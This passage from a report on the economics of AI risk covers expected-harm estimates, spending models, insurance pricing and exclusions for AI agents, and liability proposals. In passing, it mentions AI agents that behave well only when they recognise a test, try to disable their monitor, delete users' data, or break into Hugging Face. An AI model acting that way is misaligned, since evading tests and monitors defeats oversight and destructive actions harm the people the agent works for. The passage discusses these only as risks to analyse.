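For a catastrophe that costs $14.2 trillion, the answer is about 0.35% a year, or 1 in 284. The table applies the formula to several cases. All the inputs are illustrative, and the rows with deaths count only the deaths.

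| Catastrophe | Loss | Assumed chance per year | Expected harm per year | Chance per year that would match $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial damage only | $100 billion | 3.4% | $3.4 billion | 1 in 2 |
| Financial damage only | $1 trillion | 3.4% | $34 billion | 1 in 20 |
| 1 million deaths | $14.2 trillion | 3.4% | $483 billion | 1 in 284 |
| 1 million deaths | $14.2 trillion | 0.1% | $14.2 billion | 1 in 284 |
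| 800 million deaths | $11,360 trillion | 0.001% | $114 billion | 1 in 227,000 |
| Extinction (8 billion deaths) | $113,600 trillion | 0.0001% | $114 billion | 1 in 2.3 million |

Even an unlikely catastrophe can have a high expected cost if it would kill enough people. Forecasters in the tournaments gave catastrophes with around 800 million deaths a chance of roughly 0.001% to 0.04% a year. At the US value of a life, that implies expected harm of $114 billion to $4.5 trillion a year. These forecasts cover AI catastrophes in general, so only part of that harm would come from misalignment. Still, someone who thinks the 17% is absurdly high could get a larger total than someone who accepts it and expects about a million deaths.

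The comparison also depends on the accident total. If that total were only $1.2 billion, as in the earlier example, a 1 in 12,000 yearly chance of a million deaths would have the same expected cost. If the net cost of accidents were negative, any chance of catastrophe would have a higher expected cost.

Deciding how much to spend on prevention requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, as well as these totals. The totals can't serve as budgets on their own because, for example, if extinction had a 0.1% chance each year, its expected harm would be about $114 trillion a year, roughly everything the world produces.

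### Jones's estimate of what to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, includes that estimate. The model treats the economy as one person who can spend income on consumption or on reducing a single risk of extinction from AI, whether the cause is misuse or the AI itself. Spending more means consuming less now, in exchange for a better chance of being alive later. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

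s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. With a 1% risk and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying risk, effectiveness and the value of life in years of consumption gives 1.8%, so it would be worth spending a little under 1.8% of income.

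The full model adds diminishing returns. In its baseline, the chance of extinction after ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

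| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of yearly GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1%, which would be about $290 billion a year for the United States, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing.

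By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline yields about $3 of benefit. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would yield only 30 cents, so the optimal spending in the model would be zero, even though the expected harm would still be around 340,000 American deaths. The effectiveness of spending is the input with the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work reduces the risk of extinction, and Jones varies the share of the risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0% to 99%.

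Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough check. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and he argues that AI could pose at least as large a risk. The pandemic response shows that a rich country will accept such a cost when people can see the danger, but Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show the cost was worthwhile.

### What spending on asteroids implies

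Chevalier accepts that society should invest much more in reducing the risk from AI, but doubts that the standard value of a life reflects what countries will pay to prevent extinction. One test is asteroid defense, where the United States has developed and demonstrated a way to deflect asteroids at a cost that Chevalier generously puts at $3 billion. By a rough calculation, this work cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1 in 83,000. With 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved, at around $0.75 million each.

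That is about a tenth of the comparable value in Jones's model. If the analyst used $0.75 million per life in the yearly comparison, the $483 billion for a million deaths would fall to about $26 billion, less than the illustrative accident total of $50 billion.

However, low spending is better evidence of how governments behave than of what lives are worth. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Voters may want protection but be unable to tell whether the government spends enough on preventing such an unlikely event. Countries can also leave others to pay, since asteroid defence protects everyone. Chevalier expects this to be a worse problem with AI. If some countries slow down for safety, others can profit by going faster, which could undo some of the safety benefit.

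### A standard government test

Shulman and Thornley ask whether preventing catastrophe passes the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to ordinary rules. They consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, and count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their proposed programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would lower the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage points.

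If 5 billion of at most 9 billion people died, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Cutting the risk of this catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost if each life is valued at $11.8 million, the discount rate is 3% and the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points.

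The calculation gives no weight to foreigners. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test without relying on benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley add that a group of countries could justify measures too expensive for one. A $1 trillion programme with the same effect would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but could pass if several countries shared the cost.

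The weak point is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the world and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That threshold may be low, but deciding whether the programme meets it requires a judgement about an effect nobody has observed.

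The result also has little bearing on AI specifically, because at most $10 billion of the budget is for AI work and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. Under the same cautious inputs, a $10 billion AI programme would break even if it cut the chance of a catastrophe with 5 billion deaths by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade.

### Can the worst cases overwhelm the calculation?

All these calculations assume that multiplying probabilities by losses is a sensible way to decide. The climate economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about whether it still works for extreme catastrophes.

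Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that we have to estimate the probabilities of extreme events from records that contain almost none. Suppose that losses follow a bell curve but nobody knows how wide it is. Allowing for every plausible width gives a prediction with a much heavier tail than any single bell curve. Weitzman also makes the common assumption that losing another dollar hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. As losses get larger, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks, in which case the amount society should pay to avoid the risk has no upper limit. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

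Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy or people are extremely averse to risk. He developed the case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus checked whether real disasters meet that condition by examining falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a tail roughly like the one in these data, the theorem applies only if risk aversion is at least 4, which means a dollar becomes 16 times as valuable when consumption halves. Nordhaus considers that higher than people normally show. Jones uses 2, which makes the dollar four times as valuable.

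But those data are a poor guide to a global catastrophe, because every country in them had survivors and an outside world to trade with or get help from. Nordhaus found no convincing case so far of the theorem applying, but still recommended careful attention to extreme events and named "robotic enslavement" as one possibility.

Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the infinity was never the main point. Capping the possible loss removes it, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, as with the infinite means discussed earlier. Estimates of expected harm from AI depend on the cap in the same way. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as a catastrophe with 1 million deaths, so it contributes more expected harm if it is less than 8,000 times rarer. We can't tell from past events whether it is.

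Nordhaus argues that the worst cases may account for most of the total cost without affecting the choice between policies. If two safety rules would do equally little to prevent extinction, for example, an analyst can compare them by their effect on smaller disasters without knowing the chance of extinction.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

Nordhaus also describes an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption counts as infinitely bad, society should spend the money however unlikely the impact is, even if the chance is far below 1 in a trillion, but few people would accept that.

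A finite loss can cause the same problem if it is large enough. Suppose someone counts 10 trillion future people and values each life at $14.2 million. A 1 in a billion yearly chance of losing them would have an expected cost of $142 billion, nearly three times the illustrative accident total. Anyone could then make the catastrophic risk outweigh the accidents by assuming a larger future population, whatever the accident records showed.

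The usual reply is that the probabilities in dispute over AI are not tiny. Jones points to the AI researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% mentioned earlier. Even the lowest tournament estimate, 0.01% by 2030, is 1 in 10,000, the same size as the risks often used to work out the value of a life. A single programme would reduce the risk by less than that. But to justify $10 billion, AI work would need to reduce it by 1 in 65,000, which is a little larger than the reduction Chevalier attributes to asteroid defence, and governments already pay for reductions of that size.

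This is a good answer to the objection that the whole concern rests on absurdly small probabilities, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the orbits of known asteroids, whereas estimates of the chance of catastrophic misalignment come from arguments and opinion.

Ignoring every risk below some cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, someone could divide a risk of 1 in 2,000 into ten separate scenarios and ignore them all. It makes more sense to check the evidence for a small probability than to reject it for being small.

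### When a mistake can't be undone

Expected harm alone doesn't show whether anyone could correct a mistake. A company can often restore a deleted database and change its procedures, so it can learn from accidents. Weitzman argues that carbon dioxide is different because about 35% of what people add to the atmosphere remains after 100 years and 20% after 1,000 years, so waiting to see how bad things get could leave no time to respond. Developers can withdraw an AI model they still control, but not one whose copies have spread beyond their reach.

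Waiting for information is more valuable when a bad outcome would be permanent. Suppose that deploying a new agent is worth $200 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a $14.2 trillion catastrophe. Deploying it now has an expected value of $58 billion, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by $20 billion but reveal for certain whether the agent is dangerous. The company would then deploy it only if it was safe, and the expected value would be about $178 billion, roughly three times that of deploying now.

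In this example, waiting would be worthwhile even if the year of testing caught only about 15% of dangerous agents. If testing caught none, perhaps because a misaligned agent behaved well whenever it recognised a test, waiting would only lose money. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that delaying a transformative technology can be the best policy when its harms are irreversible.

Delay can do permanent harm too. If an agent would speed up the discovery of medical treatments, some people who could have been saved would die during the extra year of testing. An analyst should include those deaths in the cost of waiting, at the same value per life as deaths in a catastrophe. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

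### Giving extra weight to the worst cases

Some decision rules depart from expected value. The simplest is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule ignores probability, so it could justify spending almost any amount. It also can't rank the options if extinction is possible under all of them.

A more practical rule is to compare the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Suppose accidents cost exactly $50 billion every year, while a catastrophe would cost $14.2 trillion and has a 0.35% chance of happening each year. The expected yearly harm is about the same, but the worst 1% of years average $50 billion for accidents and about $5 trillion for catastrophe, because roughly a third of those years contain one. A government using this rule would rank catastrophe far above accidents, which is reasonable if society can absorb a steady loss but might not recover from a sudden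 one. The drawback is that the ranking then depends even more on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows.

A government could instead set a limit on the chance of catastrophe and compare costs only among the options that stay below it. Safety regulators often work this way. Saeri and colleagues write that under many frameworks for governing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and precautions would probably be mandatory. With that limit, the panel's 17% estimate for misalignment would require action however much accidents cost, while its 9% estimate with cost-effective precautions would fall just below the limit.

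## Checking the estimates against insurance prices

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so analysts can use their prices to check figures that come from invented examples and expert opinion. If insurers sold cover for agent accidents at published prices, an analyst could use those prices to estimate the losses they expected. For now, few policies name agents, and even a published price includes much more than expected losses.

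### How insurers build a premium

A premium has to cover the insurer's expected claims, its expenses, and a return to the investors whose capital it holds against bad years. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year as bad as the worst expected in 200 years.

In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an agent failure. We also assume that expenses are $4,000 per company and that investors want a 10% yearly return. If the failures are independent, a 1-in-200 year has about 19 of them, or $19 million in claims. Premiums cover the expected $10 million, so the insurer needs another $9 million of capital. If all the companies depend on one model and it fails for all of them at once, claims in the bad year reach $1 billion, and the insurer needs $990 million of capital.

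| Per company, per year | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Return on capital | $900 | $99,000 |
| Premium | $14,900 | $113,000 |

The expected harm is the same in both columns, but the second premium is more than seven times the first. An analyst who mistook the premium for the expected loss would overestimate the loss by about 50% in the first case and by a factor of more than ten in the second.

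Real premiums can also far exceed claims. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers paid out an average of 29% of their premiums in claims in recent years, so their customers paid more than three times what they received.

### Pricing agents without a claims record

Insurers normally estimate expected losses from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will work badly for agents, because claims can take a year or more to inform prices and by then businesses will be using different models. In July 2026 they proposed a formula that relies on tests and usage data while claims are scarce:

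premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms, severity, probability and exposure, make up the basic formula for expected harm. To estimate severity, an insurer can start with the cost of similar accidents that didn't involve AI, then have red teamers try to make the agent do as much damage as it can. For probability, the insurer tests the customer's own agent on realistic work. For exposure, it uses records such as the number of requests the customer sends to a model, much as some car insurers track driving.

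The other terms adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that one cause will produce claims from many customers. Suppose an agent will carry out 1 million tasks, 1 in 100,000 will cause a loss, and the average loss is $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000. Multiplying this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for work in finance, and 1.25 for the risk of shared failures gives $300,000. If the margin is 10% of the premium, the premium is about $333,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin would have to cover them too.

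The probability is the weakest input. An insurer that tested agents mainly on hazards, like those in the incidents Wang and colleagues rebuilt, could set a price many times too high unless it also knew how often customers' agents met such hazards in ordinary work. The insurer would eventually see the error in its claims, but at that price it might sell too few policies to find out.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and maintains a standard for certifying them. The company would gain if insurers adopted the proposal, which includes rewarding customers for certification. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated and point to the company's financial interest. The pricing formula can be judged on its merits, but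 the report's claim that insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars per business by 2030 needs more caution.

### From silent cover to exclusions

According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent cover as of March 2026. Insurers mostly didn't consider agents when they set the premiums for those policies, so the premiums contain almost no information about agents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as finding that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks.

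Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for US policies. In January 2026 it made three exclusions for harm arising from generative AI available for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business harms other people or their property (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a business's products and completed work.

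Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed by April to use these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. Some insurers' own wording is broader than ISO's. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

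An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. CSIS reports that AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that the increase in filings will probably be followed by adoption.

The ISO forms also matter little for the most familiar agent accidents. When a coding agent deletes its user's database, general liability insurance would not normally pay for the user's loss of its own data, even without an exclusion. ISO's definition of generative AI covers both chatbots that only produce text and agents that act. In July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

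### Affirmative cover

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. In August 2026, Rosanes (2026) noted in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaced the cover that the new exclusions removed. Specialist companies sell some alternatives. AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla, an agency backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million for problems such as hallucinations and poor performance. Munich Re's aiSure, on the market since 2018, pays when an AI system fails to meet an accuracy level or error rate that the insurer and customer agreed in advance.

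Cowbell's new policy, available from 1 January 2027, more closely matches the accidents in the earlier records. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists cover for money lost through an agent's unapproved actions, charges from runaway loops, and the cost of investigating an incident. The policy also covers agents that attackers have manipulated, so its claims will combine errors, small misaligned acts and attacks. An analyst would have to separate these before using the total.

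Coalition, a cyber insurer, has taken the opposite approach. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that Coalition added AI wording to its existing cyber and technology policies in December 2026, and that its head of cyber underwriting, Michael Phillips, argued against moving AI liability into a separate policy. Combining the coverage helps customers avoid disputes over which policy should pay, but it is less useful for measuring risk, because a single premium for cyberattacks, software faults and agents doesn't show how much the insurer charges for agents.

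Published prices are vague. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing a report by The Information, gives coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. It doesn't match premiums to limits, but a hypothetical example shows how an analyst could use a matched pair. If a business paid $300,000 a year for a $50 million limit, an insurer hoping to make a profit would have to estimate the chance of a full payout at no more than 0.6% a year. That maximum would be lower if the insurer also expected smaller claims.

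AI developers can buy more cover, but it is still small compared with their possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, to settle a single copyright case. Developers also pass some of their risk on to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a business that spends $20,000 a year and loses $1 million because of a faulty model could usually recover at most $20,000.

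### What the claims suggest

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A large broker should hear about many of its clients' claims, so this is some evidence against the highest survey figures. A literal reading of the WitnessAI survey implies that large firms lose an average of at least $2.2 million a year to agent accidents, and Marsh would probably have noticed losses of that size.

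On the other hand, a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher found that one in five insurance professionals had customers with losses linked to AI. The two reports are compatible because a loss "linked to AI" could be a fraud that used a fake video, and many losses never lead to a claim, or lead to one that the insurer files under cyber insurance.

Insurers would never receive claims for most of the costs in the illustrative yearly total. Ten-minute repairs make up five-sixths of the total, and the larger accidents average $2,000, so a policy under which the customer pays the first $10,000 of each loss would cover few of them. Accidents could therefore cost billions of dollars a year and still produce limited claims, provided that most of the total comes from small losses.

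### What an exclusion shows

An insurer may refuse a risk with a low expected loss because it can't estimate that loss, can't tell careful customers from careless ones, or fears that many customers will claim at once. The exclusions alone therefore don't show that insurers expect agents to cause enormous losses. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, reports that insurers cite the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the potential for large-scale harm.

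Suppose half of an insurer's customers have an expected loss of $1,000 a year and the other half $9,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $5,000 to break even. The lower-risk customers then have good reason to leave, and the insurer expects to lose $4,000 a year on each customer who stays. It could raise the price to $9,000, but if the remaining customers also differ in ways it can't see, the safer ones may leave again. An insurer can therefore be sensible to exclude the risk even though the average expected loss is only $5,000.

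Agents make this problem worse because it can be hard to establish what they did. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, gives the example of an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Li attributes the difficulty to sparse records and behaviour that can vary even under the same conditions. Losing an inbox is not very costly, but an insurer that can't reconstruct what happened will struggle to estimate how often it will happen again.

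Insurers also fear correlated claims, and better records of individual accidents don't remove that fear. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability and found that it failed three. CSIS lists maximum possible loss and unequal information between insurer and customer among the failed criteria.

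Legal uncertainty may explain some exclusions too. Insurers spent years arguing with customers about whether older policies covered cyberattacks, and an AI exclusion can prevent similar disputes. It may also let an insurer sell the same cover separately at a higher price. An exclusion is therefore good evidence that an insurer doesn't want to cover a risk at the current price, but weak evidence of how large the expected loss is.

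### Why catastrophes defeat private insurance

In an ordinary year, most insurance customers have no losses, and their premiums cover the claims of the few who do. This stops working when one event hits most customers at once, as a defect in a widely used model could. Adding customers then increases the insurer's losses in the worst year without making the average claim per customer more predictable.

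An insurer could in principle hold enough capital to cover a $100 billion loss, but it would be very expensive. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 200 each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year. If investors want a 10% return on the $100 billion, the capital alone costs about $10 billion a year, so customers would have to pay more than 20 times the expected loss.

The company at fault also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose that a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe with 1 million deaths, which would cost $14.2 trillion at the US value of a life. The expected harm is $14.2 billion a year. But the developer would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion, so it has little reason to buy more insurance than that. Liability cover for $10 billion has an expected payout of $10 million a year, less than a thousandth of the expected harm.

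Insurers can go bankrupt too, and capital rules based on a 1-in-200 year ignore anything rarer. An insurer could therefore accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ruinous claim, charge very little for it, and collapse if the claim came. Most of the catastrophe estimates from forecasting tournaments and from Carlsmith work out at less than 1 in 200 a year, so a low premium for such a risk might reflect only how little the insurer itself has to lose.

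Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. An insurer could therefore promise $1 trillion in the event of human extinction and charge almost nothing. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they think insuring smaller disasters with similar causes might help to control the risk.

They put the boundary of private insurance at roughly $50 billion in losses. They expect limited cover for catastrophes below it, such as another CrowdStrike outage. Disasters above it include the September 2001 attacks, which cost the United States about $150 billion, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost about $20 trillion. The boundary is a rule of thumb, and they say elsewhere that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would already strain the market. AIUC's largest limit for a single customer is currently $50 million,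 a thousandth of the boundary.

Financial catastrophes in the comparison start at $100 billion, twice the boundary, and a catastrophe with 1 million deaths would far exceed it. Private premiums therefore can't be used to estimate the expected harm in either of the original table's catastrophic cells, for error or misalignment.

### Proposals for covering catastrophes

The usual model for insuring very large risks is the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States passed in 1957 after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power on terms that electricity companies could afford. It divides the cost of an accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers pay the first, the nuclear industry collectively pays the second, and the government pays the rest. Trout and colleagues put the first layer at about $500 million and the second at about $13 billion. If the same layers applied to a $100 billion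 AI catastrophe, the government would pay about $86.5 billion.

CSIS supports a federal scheme for AI but doubts that the nuclear version would fit. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, and an accident at one does its damage in one place. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in many industries, with no single regulator to decide whether they count as one event. The second layer would also be hard to fund. Its $13 billion comes to $130 million each for 100 reactors but more than $4 billion each for the three main model providers, and a disaster could leave all three short of money at once.

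An industry mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear operators formed one after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and combined it with peer inspections and shared accident data. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar for the leading AI developers, who understand the technology better than outside insurers and would have a reason to watch one another. But a mutual with only a handful of members can't spread risk widely, and the developers may be reluctant to show competitors how their systems fail.

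Investors in a catastrophe bond put the full amount they could lose into a trust and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. An analyst could use the interest rate as something close to a market forecast of the disaster's likelihood. If investors wanted 3 percentage points more than on a safe bond, and would lose everything in a catastrophe, they could not think its chance was much above 3% a year. They would probably think it lower, since they also want compensation for taking the risk.

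Trout and colleagues doubt that the forecast would be any good, because AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do. The bonds are also expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Their prices could not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors would have no use for their money after an extinction, whichever bond they had bought.

A government backstop pays for losses above an agreed level. After September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism so quickly that some construction projects stopped, and in 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share the largest losses. Trout and colleagues think an agreed backstop would prevent a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. But companies may take more risks when taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has encouraged such risk-taking.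 They call that programme a straight subsidy, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. A free backstop would also lower private premiums without improving safety.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, would instead have courts order a company that narrowly avoids a catastrophe to pay punitive damages that reflect the harm it risked as well as the harm it did. Suppose that deploying an agent carries a 1 in 1 million chance of a $14.2 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. Ordinary damages for the near miss would cost the developer $10,000 on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $14.2 million, so a court would have to add $14.2 billion in punitive damages after a near miss to make the developer bear that cost in advance.

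The proposal addresses a gap, because a dangerous act may cause little damage. The models that broke into Hugging Face took no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small. (Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its paper.) However, the court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and an estimate 1,000 times too high would make the punitive damages 1,000 times too high. Very large awards could also bankrupt the developer and give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. Scholars disagree about whether to expand punitive damages, and some would limit or abolish them to make liability easier to insure.

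### What an analyst can learn from premiums

Premiums could become a useful check on the accident total. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect the number of affirmative AI policies, the premiums charged and the share of premiums paid out in claims. An analyst could use those figures to estimate insured losses. They could then add the costs that insurance doesn't cover, such as small repairs and losses above policy limits, and subtract transfers like the one in the Air Canada case.

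The best evidence of the net accident cost would be two insurance quotes for the same work, one with staff doing it and one with agents. If an insurer charged an accounting firm $50,000 a year when staff processed its invoices and $45,000 when agents did, with the same cover and capital costs, the insurer would presumably expect agents to cause smaller losses. The firm's premium for AI cover alone would not show this, because it leaves out the mistakes its staff no longer make.

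Even a mature market can misprice risk. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while doing too little to check their customers' security. If AI insurers do the same, competition could lower their premiums without agents becoming any safer.

Even perfect data on premiums would not settle the comparison for misalignment catastrophes. An insurer that believed the panel's estimate of a 17% chance over five years would refuse to cover the loss, and one that believed the tournaments' estimate of 0.01% might also refuse, because a single claim could ruin it.

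## Checking for bias toward harms that are easy to count

Incident databases, court awards and insurance claims all describe accidents, but there are no such records of a misalignment catastrophe. This difference may distort decisions as well as estimates. Organisations may give more weight to harms they can count than the expected harm warrants, and so focus on frequent accidents and neglect rare disasters.

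Suppose a government agency has $1 million to spend on one of two safety programmes. The first would prevent 100 accidents a year that cost $20,000 each, saving $2 million, and the accident figures would show the improvement. The second would cut the yearly chance of a $14.2 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 1 million, which is worth $14.2 million a year in expectation but wouldn't show up in any statistics. The agency is biased if it believes both estimates and still picks the first programme because it can show results. If it picks the first because the 1 in 1 million figure is a guess, it may just be cautious about weak evidence. An outsider would find it hard to tell which motive the agency had.

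Experiments show that the bias exists in individuals. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 people. In one, participants chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, 51.6% chose the higher-rated hotel. When the formats were swapped, 33.0% did. The effect also appeared in hiring decisions and real donations to charity. Chang and colleagues attribute it to numbers being easier to compare, and it was weaker when the numbers were harder to process.

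None of the main experiments involved a catastrophe, and people choosing alone may behave differently from an organisation with a risk department. The bias also favours whichever harm is quantified, which may not be the accidents.

### How an organisation comes to neglect disasters

BP's oil refinery in Texas City is a well-documented example of this bias. An explosion there in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, which covers common injuries such as falls, but had neglected process safety, which covers fires, explosions and toxic releases.

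Incident reporting was part of the problem. There had been eight earlier incidents in the system that released the fuel, but BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three weren't in any of its databases. The refinery warned in its own business plan that staff weren't reporting everything because they feared the consequences.

Performance targets made this worse. Injury rates counted towards bonuses, and BP raised the site's bonuses even though three people had died there in 2004. Executives considered intervening further at the refinery but did not, because injury rates had improved. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

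Budgets followed the same pattern. In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for a 25% cut in spending for 2005, and the head of the refinery got less than half of the cut restored. The consultants said that injuries counted for or against the managers in charge at the time, while the results of putting off maintenance might appear on "someone else's watch".

Liability can have a similar effect on AI companies. The Air Canada passenger could show how much he had lost, so a tribunal could order the airline to pay it. If an agent tries to disable its monitor and fails, nobody has a loss to claim, even if the attempt was alarming. A company that mainly fears lawsuits will therefore focus on preventing losses that a customer can prove.

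Reporting rules may not fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers at Texas City had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the explosion happened. On the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, officials from BP and the drilling company Transocean were also praising its crew for a low injury rate. These cases show that a site can have a good injury record and still neglect a disaster risk, but they can't show how often that happens, because investigators study the sites that explode.

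BP relied on the wrong count when it could also have counted warning signs of an explosion, such as overdue inspections and near misses. During more than three-quarters of the start-ups in the previous five years, the liquid in the tower that later overflowed had risen above the range of its gauge, and no operator had reported it.

### Do voters neglect disasters too?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. The paper estimates that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage, so the government was probably spending far too little on preparation.

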